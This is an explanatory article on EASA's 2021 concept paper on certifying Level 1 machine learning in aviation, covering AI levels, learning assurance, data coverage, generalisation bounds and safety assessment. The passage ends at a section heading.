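# EASA's "First Usable Guidance for Level 1 Machine Learning Applications" (2021)

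## What is the 2021 guidance, and why did aviation need it?

In December 2021 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer writes. *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* is a concept paper, a non-binding text in which the agency previews what it expects to require. Its core is a list of 72 objectives, which are numbered statements of what the applicant (the organisation asking for approval) should do or show. "Level 1" is EASA's label for systems that assist a human, such as a display that picks out the runway for a pilot who still flies the landing.

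EASA drafts the common safety and environmental rules for civil aviation in the European Union, monitors how member states apply them, and certifies new aircraft designs. National authorities do much of the operational work, such as certifying individual aircraft and licensing pilots.

### Certification and development assurance

A company that wants EASA to certify a new aircraft type has to show that the design meets a list of requirements, called the type-certification basis. Most of these requirements come from certification specifications that EASA has already published, such as CS-25 for large aeroplanes. EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* allows the agency to accept an alternative to a specification that the design cannot meet, provided other features give an equivalent level of safety. The agency can also add special conditions. For each requirement, the applicant then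 needs a means of compliance, which is a method EASA accepts for showing that the design meets the requirement.

Paragraph 1309 of the specifications covers the safety of systems and equipment. Roughly, the worse the consequences of a failure, the less likely the applicant must show it to be. For a pump or a relay, engineers can estimate a failure rate from tests and service records. Software failures come from mistakes made during development rather than from wear, and those mistakes are in every copy from the first day, so a failure rate measured on a test bench means little.

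Aviation relies on development assurance, in which engineers gain confidence in software by controlling and checking how they develop it. They write down what a function of the aircraft must do, then break that into system requirements, software requirements, and a detailed design before writing code. At every step they check the lower layer against the one above it and record the links between them. They should be able to trace each piece of code to a requirement, and each requirement to code and a test. They also measure how much of the code the tests run. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for. The main standards are ARP4754A for systems and DO-178C for software.

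How much of this an applicant must do depends on the assurance level, which reflects how severe a failure would be. Airborne items have development assurance levels (DAL) from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. Air traffic management software has software assurance levels (SWAL) from 1, the strictest, to 4. A table in the concept paper uses these existing levels to show whether an applicant should meet each objective, should meet it with an independent check, or may decide whether to meet it. In the table, SWAL 2 shares a column with DAL C, and DAL B has no counterpart in air traffic management.

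### Why trained models did not fit

The paper covers supervised learning, in which people supply examples with the right answers. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) defines it as the search for an approximation f̂ to a function f that is too complex to program directly. Suppose f takes a camera image x and returns the position of the runway in it. People label a large number of images, which gives pairs (x, f(x)), usually with small labelling errors. A cost function measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters, to reduce that distance and produce f̂.

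An engineer can write the requirement "find the runway" and inspect the code that does a neural network's arithmetic, but the same code could run a network that finds cats. The two networks would differ in their parameters, and no single parameter can be traced to a requirement. Measuring test coverage doesn't help much either, since one image is typically enough to run nearly all of the code.

EASA (2020) set out the problem in its Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0. A trained model's behaviour comes from both the data set and the learning process, so it is harder to maintain a link between that behaviour and higher-level requirements, and the applicant has to consider whether the data are complete and correct. A network with fixed parameters is deterministic in the mathematical sense, but its output is hard to predict because it depends on how a new input relates to the training data,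 and a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter it. In 2020 the trade magazine Vertical contrasted machine learning with "more traditional, deterministic software", a common distinction that EASA regards as a confusion.

The roadmap gives the example of a network that told wolves from dogs in pictures with fairly good accuracy. It identified wolves by the snow in the background. A test set in which the wolves also appeared in snow would not have exposed the fault.

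EASA concluded that design layers which rely on learning "cannot be addressed with 'development assurance' methods". Development assurance still applies to the requirements for the whole system, the hardware, and all the conventional software around the model. It does not cover the step from the requirements to the trained parameters, and the hardest part of filling that gap is showing that a model trained on a sample of data will also perform well on the data it receives in service.

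### The roadmap and the Daedalean projects

Companies were bringing AI projects to EASA before the guidance existed. EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018. The next month, the French avionics supplier Thales first approached the agency about a cockpit system with an AI assistant, according to a Thales manager cited by Aviation Today (2021). By the time EASA published the roadmap in February 2020, it had received its first applications for projects that made limited use of machine learning.

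EASA used the roadmap to sort applications into three levels. At Level 1 the machine assists a human, at Level 2 the two collaborate, and at Level 3 the machine acts with more autonomy. The agency planned guidance for each level in turn, beginning with Level 1 in 2021. It also named four "building blocks" of trustworthy AI:

- Trustworthiness analysis describes the application and assesses its safety, its security and its ethics. The ethical part comes from guidelines by a European Commission expert group, with seven headings such as accountability, privacy and human oversight.
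- Learning assurance is the new counterpart to development assurance. It covers the data, the training and the checking of the result.
- Explainability means giving people understandable information about how the system reaches its outputs.
- Safety risk mitigation adds protection, such as a monitor with a conventional backup, where nobody can open the "black box" far enough.

Guillaume Soudain, the EASA software expert who wrote the concept paper, said in Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* that the last block anticipates cases where applicants have difficulty with learning assurance or explainability.

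EASA lacked the experience to fill in this plan alone. Its staff, unlike industry's, did not develop AI, and EASA saw a risk that they would know less than the people whose work they had to judge. One remedy was the Innovation Partnership Contract, under which EASA advises a company while its project is still a concept and gets an early look at the technology. Two of these contracts, with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, led to the "Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks" (CoDANN) reports.

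The first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020. Its test case was a landing aid in which a neural network takes a camera image and outputs the likelihood that it shows a runway, along with the coordinates of the runway's corners. The team studied generalisation, meaning whether performance on the collected data carries over to new data, and worked out how to account for a neural network in a safety assessment. It also adapted the V-shaped development cycle that engineers use for ordinary avionics into a W-shaped process. EASA adopted the W-shaped process as the framework for learning assurance, made generalisation guarantees a central demand, and used the landing aid as a worked example in the concept paper.

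EASA (2021) later said that this project had shown that using neural networks in safety-critical applications was feasible. That is a broad claim to base on one landing aid. In its notice of the first report, EASA had been more careful, saying that the team had worked under certain assumptions and on a specific use case, and that the agency still had to generalise the findings.

The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, dealt with spotting other aircraft. Conventional software cuts a 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, a neural network draws a box around each aircraft or drone it detects, and more conventional software joins the boxes from successive images into tracks. The attraction is that the other aircraft needs no equipment of its own, whereas existing traffic-warning systems depend on it. Cima and colleagues, whose text is a January 2024 reissue of the 2021 report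 with an added appendix on graphics processors, took up what the first project had left out:

- how to move a model from the training computers to flight hardware without losing its performance guarantees
- what explainability is for
- how to detect inputs unlike the training data, and how to estimate the network's uncertainty

EASA was drafting the concept paper at the same time, and the two documents influenced each other. Both describe the same two uses for explainability. Developers and investigators need it to check that the data and the learning were sound, and pilots or controllers need it while they work with the system. The report also adopted EASA's new names for two steps of the W. The partners planned to add the traffic detector to the guidance as an example, but it is not in Issue 01, whose two airborne examples are the landing aid and a tool that suggests radio frequencies.

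Traffic detection is one of Daedalean's products, so EASA worked with a likely applicant to decide part of what it would ask of applicants. EASA also drew on other industry projects, and the report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of any future approval.

### From four blocks to 72 objectives

EASA released a draft in April 2021 and took comments for ten weeks, until 30 June. Issue 01 followed in December and is 174 pages long.

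The roadmap had offered little more than headings for much of this. For example, it had a single line on "independence between training and test data sets", which became objective DM-09 in the concept paper. Under that objective, the applicant should divide the data into three separate and independent sets for training, validation and testing. Another line in the roadmap mentioned a need for enhanced data recorders in accident investigation. Under objective EXP-04, the applicant should provide the means to record the operational data investigators need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

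| Building block | Objectives | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness analysis | 14 | Users, tasks and operating concept (5), AI level (1), safety (4), information security (2), ethics and data protection (2) |
| Learning assurance | 39 | Planning, requirements and architecture (5), data (11), training and the trained model (13), implementation on the operational hardware (8), configuration management (1), quality assurance (1) |
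| Explainability | 17 | Explanations for developers and investigators, explanations for users, monitoring in service |
| Safety risk mitigation | 2 | Deciding whether extra protection is necessary, and providing it |

Under four further provisions, the organisation itself should adapt its processes to AI, assess safety continuously from operational data, keep its AI systems open to audit, and adjust its risk management.

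Many objectives come with an anticipated means of compliance (MOC), a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept. Under objective DM-08, for example, the applicant should ensure that the data suit a stable model and a learning process that converges. The suggested means is normalisation, which puts inputs of very different sizes on a common scale. One version replaces each value x with (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min), so that all values fall between 0 and 1. Other objectives have no MOC. DM-04, on the quality of the labels, has only explanatory text, although bad labels would undermine every later step.

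The figure of 72 objectives somewhat overstates how much was new. Configuration management, quality assurance and requirements validation are established practice in aviation, and objective SA-04 concerns an assessment that only certain air navigation service providers carry out. The title *First usable guidance* was accurate in that an applicant could now plan against a list of objectives, but there were too few methods for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) still reports that no regulatory guidelines exist on which tools and methods to use.

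### Legal standing

Following the concept paper is voluntary, and EASA does not guarantee that doing so will lead to final approval. EASA described the objectives as neither definitive nor detailed guidance and accepted no liability for their accuracy.

The paper could still carry force within a particular project, through a Certification Review Item (CRI). A reply on EASA's community site describes a CRI as a structured discussion, during a certification project, about technical details, the applicable rules and how to interpret them. It ends in an agreement between the applicant and EASA, for instance on a special condition or an acceptable means of compliance. EASA expected to build the CRIs for the first machine-learning applications from the concept paper. An objective included in a CRI becomes part of the agreement.

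CRIs can also contribute to the general rules. In a 2019 answer to the request *Please provide better access to „non-published“ Certification Review Items (CRI)*, EASA described their contents as temporary material that is later incorporated into documents such as the certification specifications. As the request suggests, not all CRIs are public, so outsiders may have trouble finding out how the agency applied an objective in the early projects.

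For airborne systems at Level 1, EASA saw no need to change the certification regulations. Paragraph 1309 and neighbouring paragraphs set out what a system must achieve regardless of its technology, and EASA considered them still valid for AI. The means of compliance were incomplete, however, and the gaps varied by building block. Existing guidance on safety and security assessment applied in full, while the ethics assessment was mostly new. Learning assurance had to supplement the existing standards for system, software and hardware development. Explainability was also new, though EASA thought existing human-factors guidance might be enough for systems that only help gather and analyse information.

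Outside aircraft design, some existing rules suited Level 1 systems better than others. Maintenance rules assume that a human signs off each task, and Level 1 systems do not change that. The aircrew training rules were less suitable. They date back almost two decades, refer to traditional teaching methods and do not cover product design, so EASA would have to create or adapt all four building blocks for them.

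## Which systems did it cover, and what had to be shown about the whole system?

The concept paper applied to every field that EASA regulates, from cockpit equipment to runway inspection and pilot training, but only to Level 1 systems whose models were trained by supervised learning and then frozen. Models that find patterns in unlabelled data or learn by trial and error were outside its scope. A frozen model's parameters stay fixed once the authority has approved the system, and EASA stated that it would not accept models that go on learning in service.

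The evidence for an approval applies to one set of parameters, so it would no longer apply if those parameters changed in flight. A company can still retrain a frozen model and submit the new version as a design change, although EASA thought it might need new guidance on which of these changes count as major.

### Limits by assurance level

For the most critical functions, EASA anticipated "a limitation on the validity of applications". The limitation would apply to any AI/ML constituent (the part of a system that contains a trained model, with the hardware and software around it) that includes items at DAL A or B, or at SWAL 1 or 2. The wording does not amount to a ban, and EASA planned to revisit it after gaining experience. The cut-off is slightly inconsistent because it includes SWAL 2 but not DAL C, its counterpart in the table of objectives.

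Engineers can sometimes justify a lower assurance level for one item because a second, independent item would catch its failures. EASA ruled this out for items inside an AI/ML constituent. Different parts of a system could still have different levels, but the parts without AI should generally have the higher one.

Below the cut-off, the requirements vary with both the assurance level and the AI level. The trustworthiness analysis, however, applies in full to every application. Explanations for developers and investigators are necessary at every AI level, and the work they take depends mainly on how critical the system is. The need for explanations for pilots and controllers depends much more on the AI level.

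For low-criticality systems, the existing software standard may be nearly enough. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviewed the limited subset of DO-178C objectives that apply to Level D software and concluded that a machine-learning workflow could satisfy them. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempted DAL C, the highest airborne level outside EASA's restriction. Its case for at least one DO-178C objective relied on protective architecture in the system.

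### Classifying the system

Under objective CL-01, the applicant should assign the system an AI level and justify the choice. EASA started from the four functions that a machine can take over in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000): acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying out the action. EASA then considered whether the machine supports a person in the function or performs it automatically, and how far a person can intervene.

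| AI level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports a person in acquiring or analysing information | Showing the pilot where the runway is |
| 1B | Supports a person in making a decision | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically, while a person oversees every step and can override it | Deciding to continue an automatic landing, which the pilot can overrule |
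| 3A | Decides or acts automatically, and a person overrides it when safety requires | Flying a fleet of drones whose operator ends one flight after an alert |
| 3B | Decides or acts automatically, and nobody can override it | Fully autonomous flight |

Even Level 3B removes people only from the system's operation. Soudain told Aviation Week that humans must fully oversee the design phase at every level.

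A system is Level 1B rather than 1A if it helps a person make a decision, meaning choose a course of action among alternatives. Two alternatives are enough, such as accepting a suggestion or amending it. Carrying out a predefined task, such as following a set route or landing the aircraft, does not count as a decision, so landing guidance can be 1A. A system moves from 1B to Level 2 if it makes the decision automatically, or if it carries out an action automatically, even when a person chose that action.

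A tool might listen to air traffic control, recognise the radio frequency in a controller's instruction and suggest it to the pilot. This tool is Level 1B because the pilot has to accept or correct the suggestion. If it also contacts air traffic control by itself once the pilot has accepted, it is Level 2, which the 2021 guidance does not cover.

EASA is less clear about the intermediate version, which tunes the radio automatically after the pilot accepts. EASA discusses it under 1B in the annex of worked examples, but notes that it would need a different level of assessment from a version where the pilot tunes by hand. The wording of the boundary suggests that automatic tuning is an automatic action, and therefore Level 2. EASA's rule is that an applicant in doubt should assume the higher class.

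The applicant should classify the system by the user's overall tasks. Classifying it by small internal functions could give too high a level, since many of those run without human oversight. The level is based on the system's most advanced capability and stays the same throughout operation, even in a degraded mode.

The boundary between 1A and 1B is still easy to get wrong. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model drafts hazard scenarios for safety analysts. The paper classifies the tool as 1A because experts review every output and the model makes no decisions, but both would also be true of a 1B system. 1A may be the right answer, but an analyst who accepts or rejects a drafted scenario is doing much the same thing as a pilot who accepts or rejects a suggested frequency.

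### Users, tasks and operating conditions

The trustworthiness analysis starts with the system's users. The applicant should list them, along with their roles, responsibilities and assumed training (CO-01), and identify the tasks they will perform with the system (CO-02). After defining what belongs to the system (CO-03), the applicant writes a concept of operations (CO-04), which describes, from the users' point of view, how they will work with the system and who does what. It includes the operational design domain (ODD), the range of operating conditions in which the system is designed to work. The applicant then does a functional analysis (CO-05), breaking the system's job into parts and identifying which ones the trained model performs.

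EASA worked through these steps for the landing aid from the first Daedalean project. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes the images. Two flight computers prepare each image, run the neural network that finds the runway, and track the result from one image to the next. A cockpit display shows the runway to the pilot. The item that runs the network performs only two of the system's 15 functions: detecting the runway in an image and monitoring the network's behaviour. Giving both to the same item is questionable, since one fault could disable the network and its monitor.

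In the concept of operations, the display shows the runway from when the network detects it, in cruise or in a holding pattern, until the pilot confirms the landing or goes around. The flight computer gives no guidance. EASA classifies the system as 1A because it adds information without suggesting an action. The list of functions doesn't quite match this description, because it includes computing flight director commands, which are steering cues for the pilot.

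The ODD is much sketchier. The example gives these operating parameters and leaves the rest of the list open:

- altitude, from 0 to an unspecified maximum
- angle of approach, from 0 to 90
- time of day, from 6 to 21
- rain, yes or no

A real applicant would need far more than this. In much of Europe, the hours from 6:00 to 21:00 are almost all daylight in June but include hours of darkness in December, so the time of day is a poor guide to light levels without the season and latitude. EASA asks applicants to consider such links because the acceptable range of one parameter can depend on the value of another.

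The ODD determines which data the applicant has to collect, so an error in it carries over into every later step. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* criticises EASA's framework for giving only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the operation into an ODD for the AI/ML constituent, and on how to keep the two traceable to each other.

### The safety assessment

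EASA wanted systems with AI to be at least as safe as conventional ones, and it stayed as close as possible to existing safety assessment methods. The applicant works out which failures could occur in the planned operation and how severe they would be, sets safety objectives to match, designs an architecture that meets them, and assigns assurance levels.

For an AI-based system, the applicant should also define metrics for the performance and reliability of the AI/ML constituent (SA-01). The safety assessment (SA-02) should cover how the model can fail, how the system would detect each failure, and what happens when inputs fall outside the ODD. The assessment also uses an estimate of the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error in development and its expected error in operation.

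For the landing aid, EASA suggests measuring precision, the share of reported runways that are real, and recall, the share of real runways that the system reports. For the runway's position, it suggests the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A is the area the network marks and B is the true area. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the areas do not overlap.

The landing aid can contribute to failures up to Hazardous, the class just below Catastrophic. The example objective for that class is a probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. EASA supposes that the applicant can guarantee a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per image. At one image per second, a rate of 10⁻⁴ would mean 0.36 failures per hour, more than three million times the objective. EASA's remedy is to add other parts around the network, such as filtering or tracking across successive images. How much they help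 depends on whether the errors are independent, and low sun that hides the runway in one image will probably hide it in the next.

An air traffic example has a simpler safeguard. A neural network estimates how fast aircraft will climb and descend, in a European system that computes roughly 300 million flight trajectories a day. The surrounding software has to check each prediction against set criteria and be able to fall back on a conventional calculation. The assessment also assumes that the network cannot make consecutive wrong predictions for different flights, because testing would reveal the design fault first. That assumption demands a lot of testing, since one flaw in a shared model could affect many flights.

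### Is assistance low-risk?

EASA started with systems that assist a human, but these can still be risky. A person who makes the final decision can catch the machine's errors only by checking its advice. A pilot who has accepted hundreds of correct frequencies may not look closely at the next one, and EASA acknowledges a risk of complacency and over-reliance in the radio example. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so an applicant can't assume that pilots will stay as alert as they were without the tool. In its coverage of the second Daedalean project, Aviation Today (2021) quoted a similar warning that "pilot advisory" uses such as landing guidance "carry actual safety risks".

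EASA assesses criticality separately from the AI level. The landing aid is at the lowest AI level, but its failures can still be Hazardous. A Hazardous failure normally calls for DAL B, so the paper's restriction could apply to the landing aid, one of its main examples, unless the design assigns DAL B to a part without AI. EASA does not say which assurance level the landing aid would have.

This separation is sound in principle, since calling a system "assistance" does not lower its assurance level. But the severity rating depends partly on how assessors expect pilots to react to wrong information. If they assume the pilot will look out of the window and notice the error, they will rate the failure as less severe, and that rating will be too optimistic if pilots over-rely on the system.

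The label is also a poor guide to whether a person or a machine uses the output. A machine may make some of the decisions based on the trajectory predictor's output, but EASA still classifies the predictor as 1A because it considers the prediction many steps removed from the decision.

### Security and ethics

The applicant should identify the security risks that could affect safety, including those specific to AI (IS-01), and document how to reduce them (IS-02). EASA named two types of attack. Data poisoning is tampering with the training, validation or test data. An adversarial attack uses a crafted input that looks genuine to a person but makes the model give a wrong output. The applicant should tell EASA early which scenarios the assessment will consider. EASA had no general answer on how to protect these systems and warned that their protection might degrade faster than that of standard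 aviation technology. It therefore wanted them to fail safely even under unforeseen attacks.

EASA suggests using the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire by the European Commission's expert group, for the ethics assessment (ET-01). Much of it requires no separate work, because EASA considers the applicant's safety, security and technical evidence enough to answer the questions on human oversight, robustness and transparency. For privacy, the applicant should comply with data protection law (ET-02). The applicant does need to answer the environmental questions, such as whether the system uses extra energy, makes the aircraft noisier or leads to more traffic.

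EASA leaves the questions on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness to other authorities, along with those on work, skills, society and democracy. The applicant first checks whether the system could have an effect in any of these areas and, if not, records that finding. If it could, the applicant considers the ALTAI questions, and a competent European or national authority assesses the answers.

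It makes sense for an aviation agency to stay out of questions about democracy. But another question is whether the system could de-skill the workforce, and EASA would seem better placed to judge that than a labour authority, because a pilot who gets out of practice at finding runways by eye is a safety problem.

### Explaining, monitoring and recording

EASA's definition of explainability requires the information people receive to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with detail and timing that suit the audience.

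Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators want detail about how the model works internally. The applicant should list these people (EXP-01), specify the explanations they need (EXP-02) and document the methods for producing them (EXP-03). Some methods explain the model as a whole, for example by finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of a network. Others explain a single output. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. EASA offered these methods only as examples, mainly for image networks, because the research was still developing.

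At Level 1A, EASA expected the work of pilots and controllers to stay much the same, so the existing human-factors rules for cockpit design are enough for a system such as a traffic display with better detection. At Level 1B, the user has to judge a suggestion, such as an alternative route, which called for new guidance on explanations. An explanation should be clear (EXP-06), help the user assess whether the suggestion is appropriate (EXP-07), arrive at the right moment (EXP-10) and indicate how reliable the output is (EXP-13). It might cover the goal, the sources of the data or the weight of each factor. A pilot in an emergency has no time for a long explanation, so some of it has to be given beforehand, in training.

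Over-reliance does not fit well into this scheme. One ALTAI question is whether users could come to over-rely on the system, and EASA refers it to the guidance on explanations for users, which was still under development. That guidance adds nothing new for a 1A system, so only the existing cockpit rules apply to the landing aid. EASA also observes that users who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations. However, users who trust it too much probably need the detail most.

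Once the system is in service, monitoring should check whether the inputs stay within the ODD (EXP-14) and the outputs within the specified performance limits (EXP-15). Users should see any deviation and be trained in how to respond (EXP-16).

The recording of operational data (EXP-04) should start automatically no later than the system does and continue until the system stops. EASA distinguishes two purposes, though one recorder may serve both:

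- **Safety monitoring:** The organisation that uses the system looks for deviations and long-term trends. It should keep the data for at least 30 days.
- **Accident investigation:** Investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before the event. It should be possible to keep this data for at least 60 days, on memory that can survive a crash if the equipment is exposed to one.

### Safety risk mitigation

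After planning this work, the applicant should decide whether the learning assurance and explainability objectives are covered well enough (SRM-01). If gaps remain, it should add a layer of protection (SRM-02). EASA considers this more likely to be necessary for systems with a higher AI level or a more critical function, and experience in service also affects the need for it.

The main protection is a monitor with a conventional backup. The monitor checks the model's output and disables the AI-based system when something is wrong. Where it makes sense, users may also get a switch to turn the function off so that wrong outputs don't distract them. EASA also mentions "licensing" an AI as a longer-term idea.

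In the landing example, EASA considers that the applicant can fully cover every objective and so needs no extra layer of mitigation. That conclusion is hard to check because EASA does not work through the explainability objectives in the example. EASA did not intend its examples to be complete, but applicants can learn little from this one about how large a gap would call for mitigation.

EASA does not allow safety risk mitigation to make up for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. For safety, this is probably because the safety assessment identifies the failures that a monitor has to catch, and must also evaluate the monitor and its independence from the model. If the applicant has missed a hazard, the monitor will probably miss it too. A weak security assessment could leave the monitor open to the same attack as the model. A backup system also does not address a breach of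 data protection law.

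## How was an applicant to show that a trained model can be relied on?

The safety assessment sets a limit on how often a model may fail. The applicant uses learning assurance to show, from a sample of data, that the model will stay within that limit in service.

### The W-shaped process

The V-shaped cycle for ordinary avionics goes down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The cycle for a trained model is W-shaped, with one V for each of two stages. Engineers first build the model from data on training computers and check it there. They then convert it into the inference model, which runs on the hardware used in service, and check that too.

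At the start of the W-shaped process, the applicant documents what the AI/ML constituent must do, including its safety requirements, operational design domain (ODD) and performance monitoring (DA-02). The next steps are data management, training, verification of the trained model, conversion, verification of the inference model, and an independent review of the data and the learning. Finally, engineers use conventional methods to verify that the complete system meets the requirements.

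EASA expected engineers to repeat parts of this process many times, which can spoil the test data. If engineers see poor test results and go back to improve the data or the training, they have used the test set to shape the model and may need to create a new test set.

### Completeness and representativeness of the data

Under DM-01, the applicant should set quality requirements for the data. These cover the data's source, accuracy, labelling and protection from corruption, and how complete, representative and independent the data sets must be.

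DM-09 requires three data sets. Engineers fit the model's parameters to the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and keep the test set for checking the trained model and the inference model. For highly critical applications, EASA wants a separately sampled test set, ideally of real data, with synthetic data for conditions such as those beyond the flight envelope. In the landing aid example, a separate group creates the test set and the developers have no access to it.

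Under DM-10, the applicant should check the data against the requirements. Data are complete if they cover the whole ODD. They are representative if each example is an independent draw and the conditions occur in the same proportions as in operation. A data set with as many snowy images as clear ones could be complete, but it would not be representative of an airport where it snows twice a year.

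To check completeness, EASA suggested dividing the ODD into cells, with one dimension for each operating parameter, and counting the examples in each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten intervals per parameter, four parameters give 10,000 cells and ten give 10 billion. EASA acknowledged that the approach might not scale and left room for alternatives.

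Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried the method on a collision-avoidance system with only five variables, such as relative altitude and time to closest approach. These gave 55,296,000 cells. They cut this to 192,000 by ignoring the system's previous advice and holding the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed, so the remaining cells cannot be used to check whether the data cover encounters with a climbing or descending intruder. Even then, 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data reached only 3.36% of the cells. This is unsurprising, since the simulations were not designed for coverage, but it shows that a large data set can leave most of an ODD empty. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a cell counts as covered once it contains a single example, whether or not the model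 behaves correctly there.

To check that the data are representative, engineers can use standard statistical tests on simple parameters. For instance, they could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of altitudes in the data with the distribution expected in service.

Both checks are much harder for images. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, far too many to divide into cells. Engineers can check altitude or average brightness, but a data set could pass those tests and still lack images of runways next to water, or of runways with fresh paint. EASA accepted that nobody can list every possible background.

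It suggests using a distribution discriminator for such data, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. This probability should be high for suitable data and low for unsuitable data. The discriminator has the advantage that engineers can test it with unlabelled images, but they can test it only on the kinds of unsuitable image they have thought to collect.

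### Training

The applicant should document the model's architecture (LM-01) and training choices such as the learning algorithm and the cost function (LM-02). The applicant should also account for the trade-off between bias and variance (LM-07). A model family has high bias if it is too simple to capture real patterns, and high variance if it is so flexible that it fits noise in its training data and changes a lot when those data change. Engineers can estimate both by retraining on random resamples of the data.

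The means EASA suggests for the next objective, LM-08, is less convincing. It measures the selected model's bias by the mean of its training error, and the model's variance by the statistical variance of that error. Taken literally, this would give a network that had memorised its training data a perfect score on both, although a variance check should catch memorisation.

### The generalisation guarantee

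Under LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation guarantees". EASA defines the generalisation gap as

G = |E_out − E_in|

where E_in is the model's error on the training data and E_out is its expected error in operation. Nobody can measure E_out directly, so a guarantee takes the form

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the accepted risk that the gap exceeds ε because the training data were an unlucky sample.

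Statistical learning theory offers ways to calculate ε. EASA gives one based on the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis:

G < √((d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way with two labels, given some arrangement of the points. For example, straight lines in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no four points can be separated in all sixteen, so d = 3. A more flexible family can fit more coincidental patterns, so a low training error is weaker evidence that the model will do well on new data.

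With d = 1,000, N = 100,000 and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.23. A model that got 2% of its training examples wrong would therefore be guaranteed only to have an error rate of no more than 25%, and that guarantee is useless for a landing aid. Neural networks are usually far more flexible than this, and with d = 100,000 the bound rises to about 0.83.

EASA conceded that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. Until sharper bounds arrived, its fallback was a guarantee based on a large test set. The concept paper includes no worked example of this, but Hoeffding's inequality illustrates the difference. For N independent test examples, it gives

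ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

With 100,000 test examples and the same δ, this is about 0.006. The result is much better because the model is fixed before it is tested, so the calculation doesn't have to allow for the other models that training might have produced.

The fallback still requires a lot of data. A margin of 0.006 is about 60 times the failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per image that EASA assumed for the landing aid. A calculation suited to rare errors gives a tighter margin, and with it about 69,000 independent images without a single failure would support that probability at 99.9% confidence. But images from the same approach look alike, so collecting that many independent images could take tens of thousands of separate approaches.

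Both kinds of bound also assume that the data come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. If the applicant checked only weakly that the data were representative, the guarantee is weak too, however small ε is.

### From an error rate to a safety case

The applicant then uses the estimate in the safety assessment (SA-02). They choose an error metric that reflects the hazard, add the generalisation gap to the measured error, and may use the result as a failure rate for the AI/ML constituent. If the rate is too high, they can constrain the training further to get a stronger guarantee, or change the system around the model.

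EASA acknowledged that, because the errors are averages, a model could have an excellent overall error rate and still fail every time at one airport. It also said that linking probability in machine learning to safety analysis was challenging and needed further investigation. Unlike a pump's failures, a frozen model's failures depend on chance only through which inputs the model receives.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, found that the available guidance still did not explain how to derive a model's performance target from a safety objective. In Pai's example, a network looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, and the probability that the system misses a sign must not exceed 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. If misses are independent, the network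 can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet this requirement. Pai set a stricter limit of 10% for testing and used Hoeffding's inequality to calculate that engineers would need 26,393 independent samples.

Pai recognises that successive video images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the target, as long as engineers verify the system with realistic sequences. This overstates how useful the target is. If the network missed signs because of dirt that affected all 12 images of a sign, a 10% miss rate per image could mean missing 10% of signs, which is 500 times the objective. The calculation is a useful starting point, but most of the evidence that the system meets the objective would have to come from verification.

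### Are there usable bounds now?

Researchers have made progress since 2021 on bounds on the error of neural networks, but Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, still describe most of these bounds as impossible to compute, too loose to rule anything out, or valid only for certain kinds of model. Their method trains a simpler surrogate whose error they can bound, and measures how often it disagrees with the real model on unlabelled data. The real model's error can't exceed the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement.

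Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, obtained some of the tightest guarantees for unmodified networks. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 12.4% for a network with a measured error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they guaranteed at most 44.6% for a measured error of 19.4%. For handwritten digits, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports guaranteed maximum error rates of 8.8% to 9.4% for networks that got 0.8% to 1.0% of the test images wrong.

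These bounds give some information about the networks, which EASA could not expect in 2021. They are still of little use to an applicant, who needs a labelled test set anyway. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to them at 95% confidence would give an upper bound of about 5.7% on the first network's error, less than half the published bound. Göring and colleagues also warn that their bound does not certify robustness or the overall safety of a deployed system.

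### Stability and robustness

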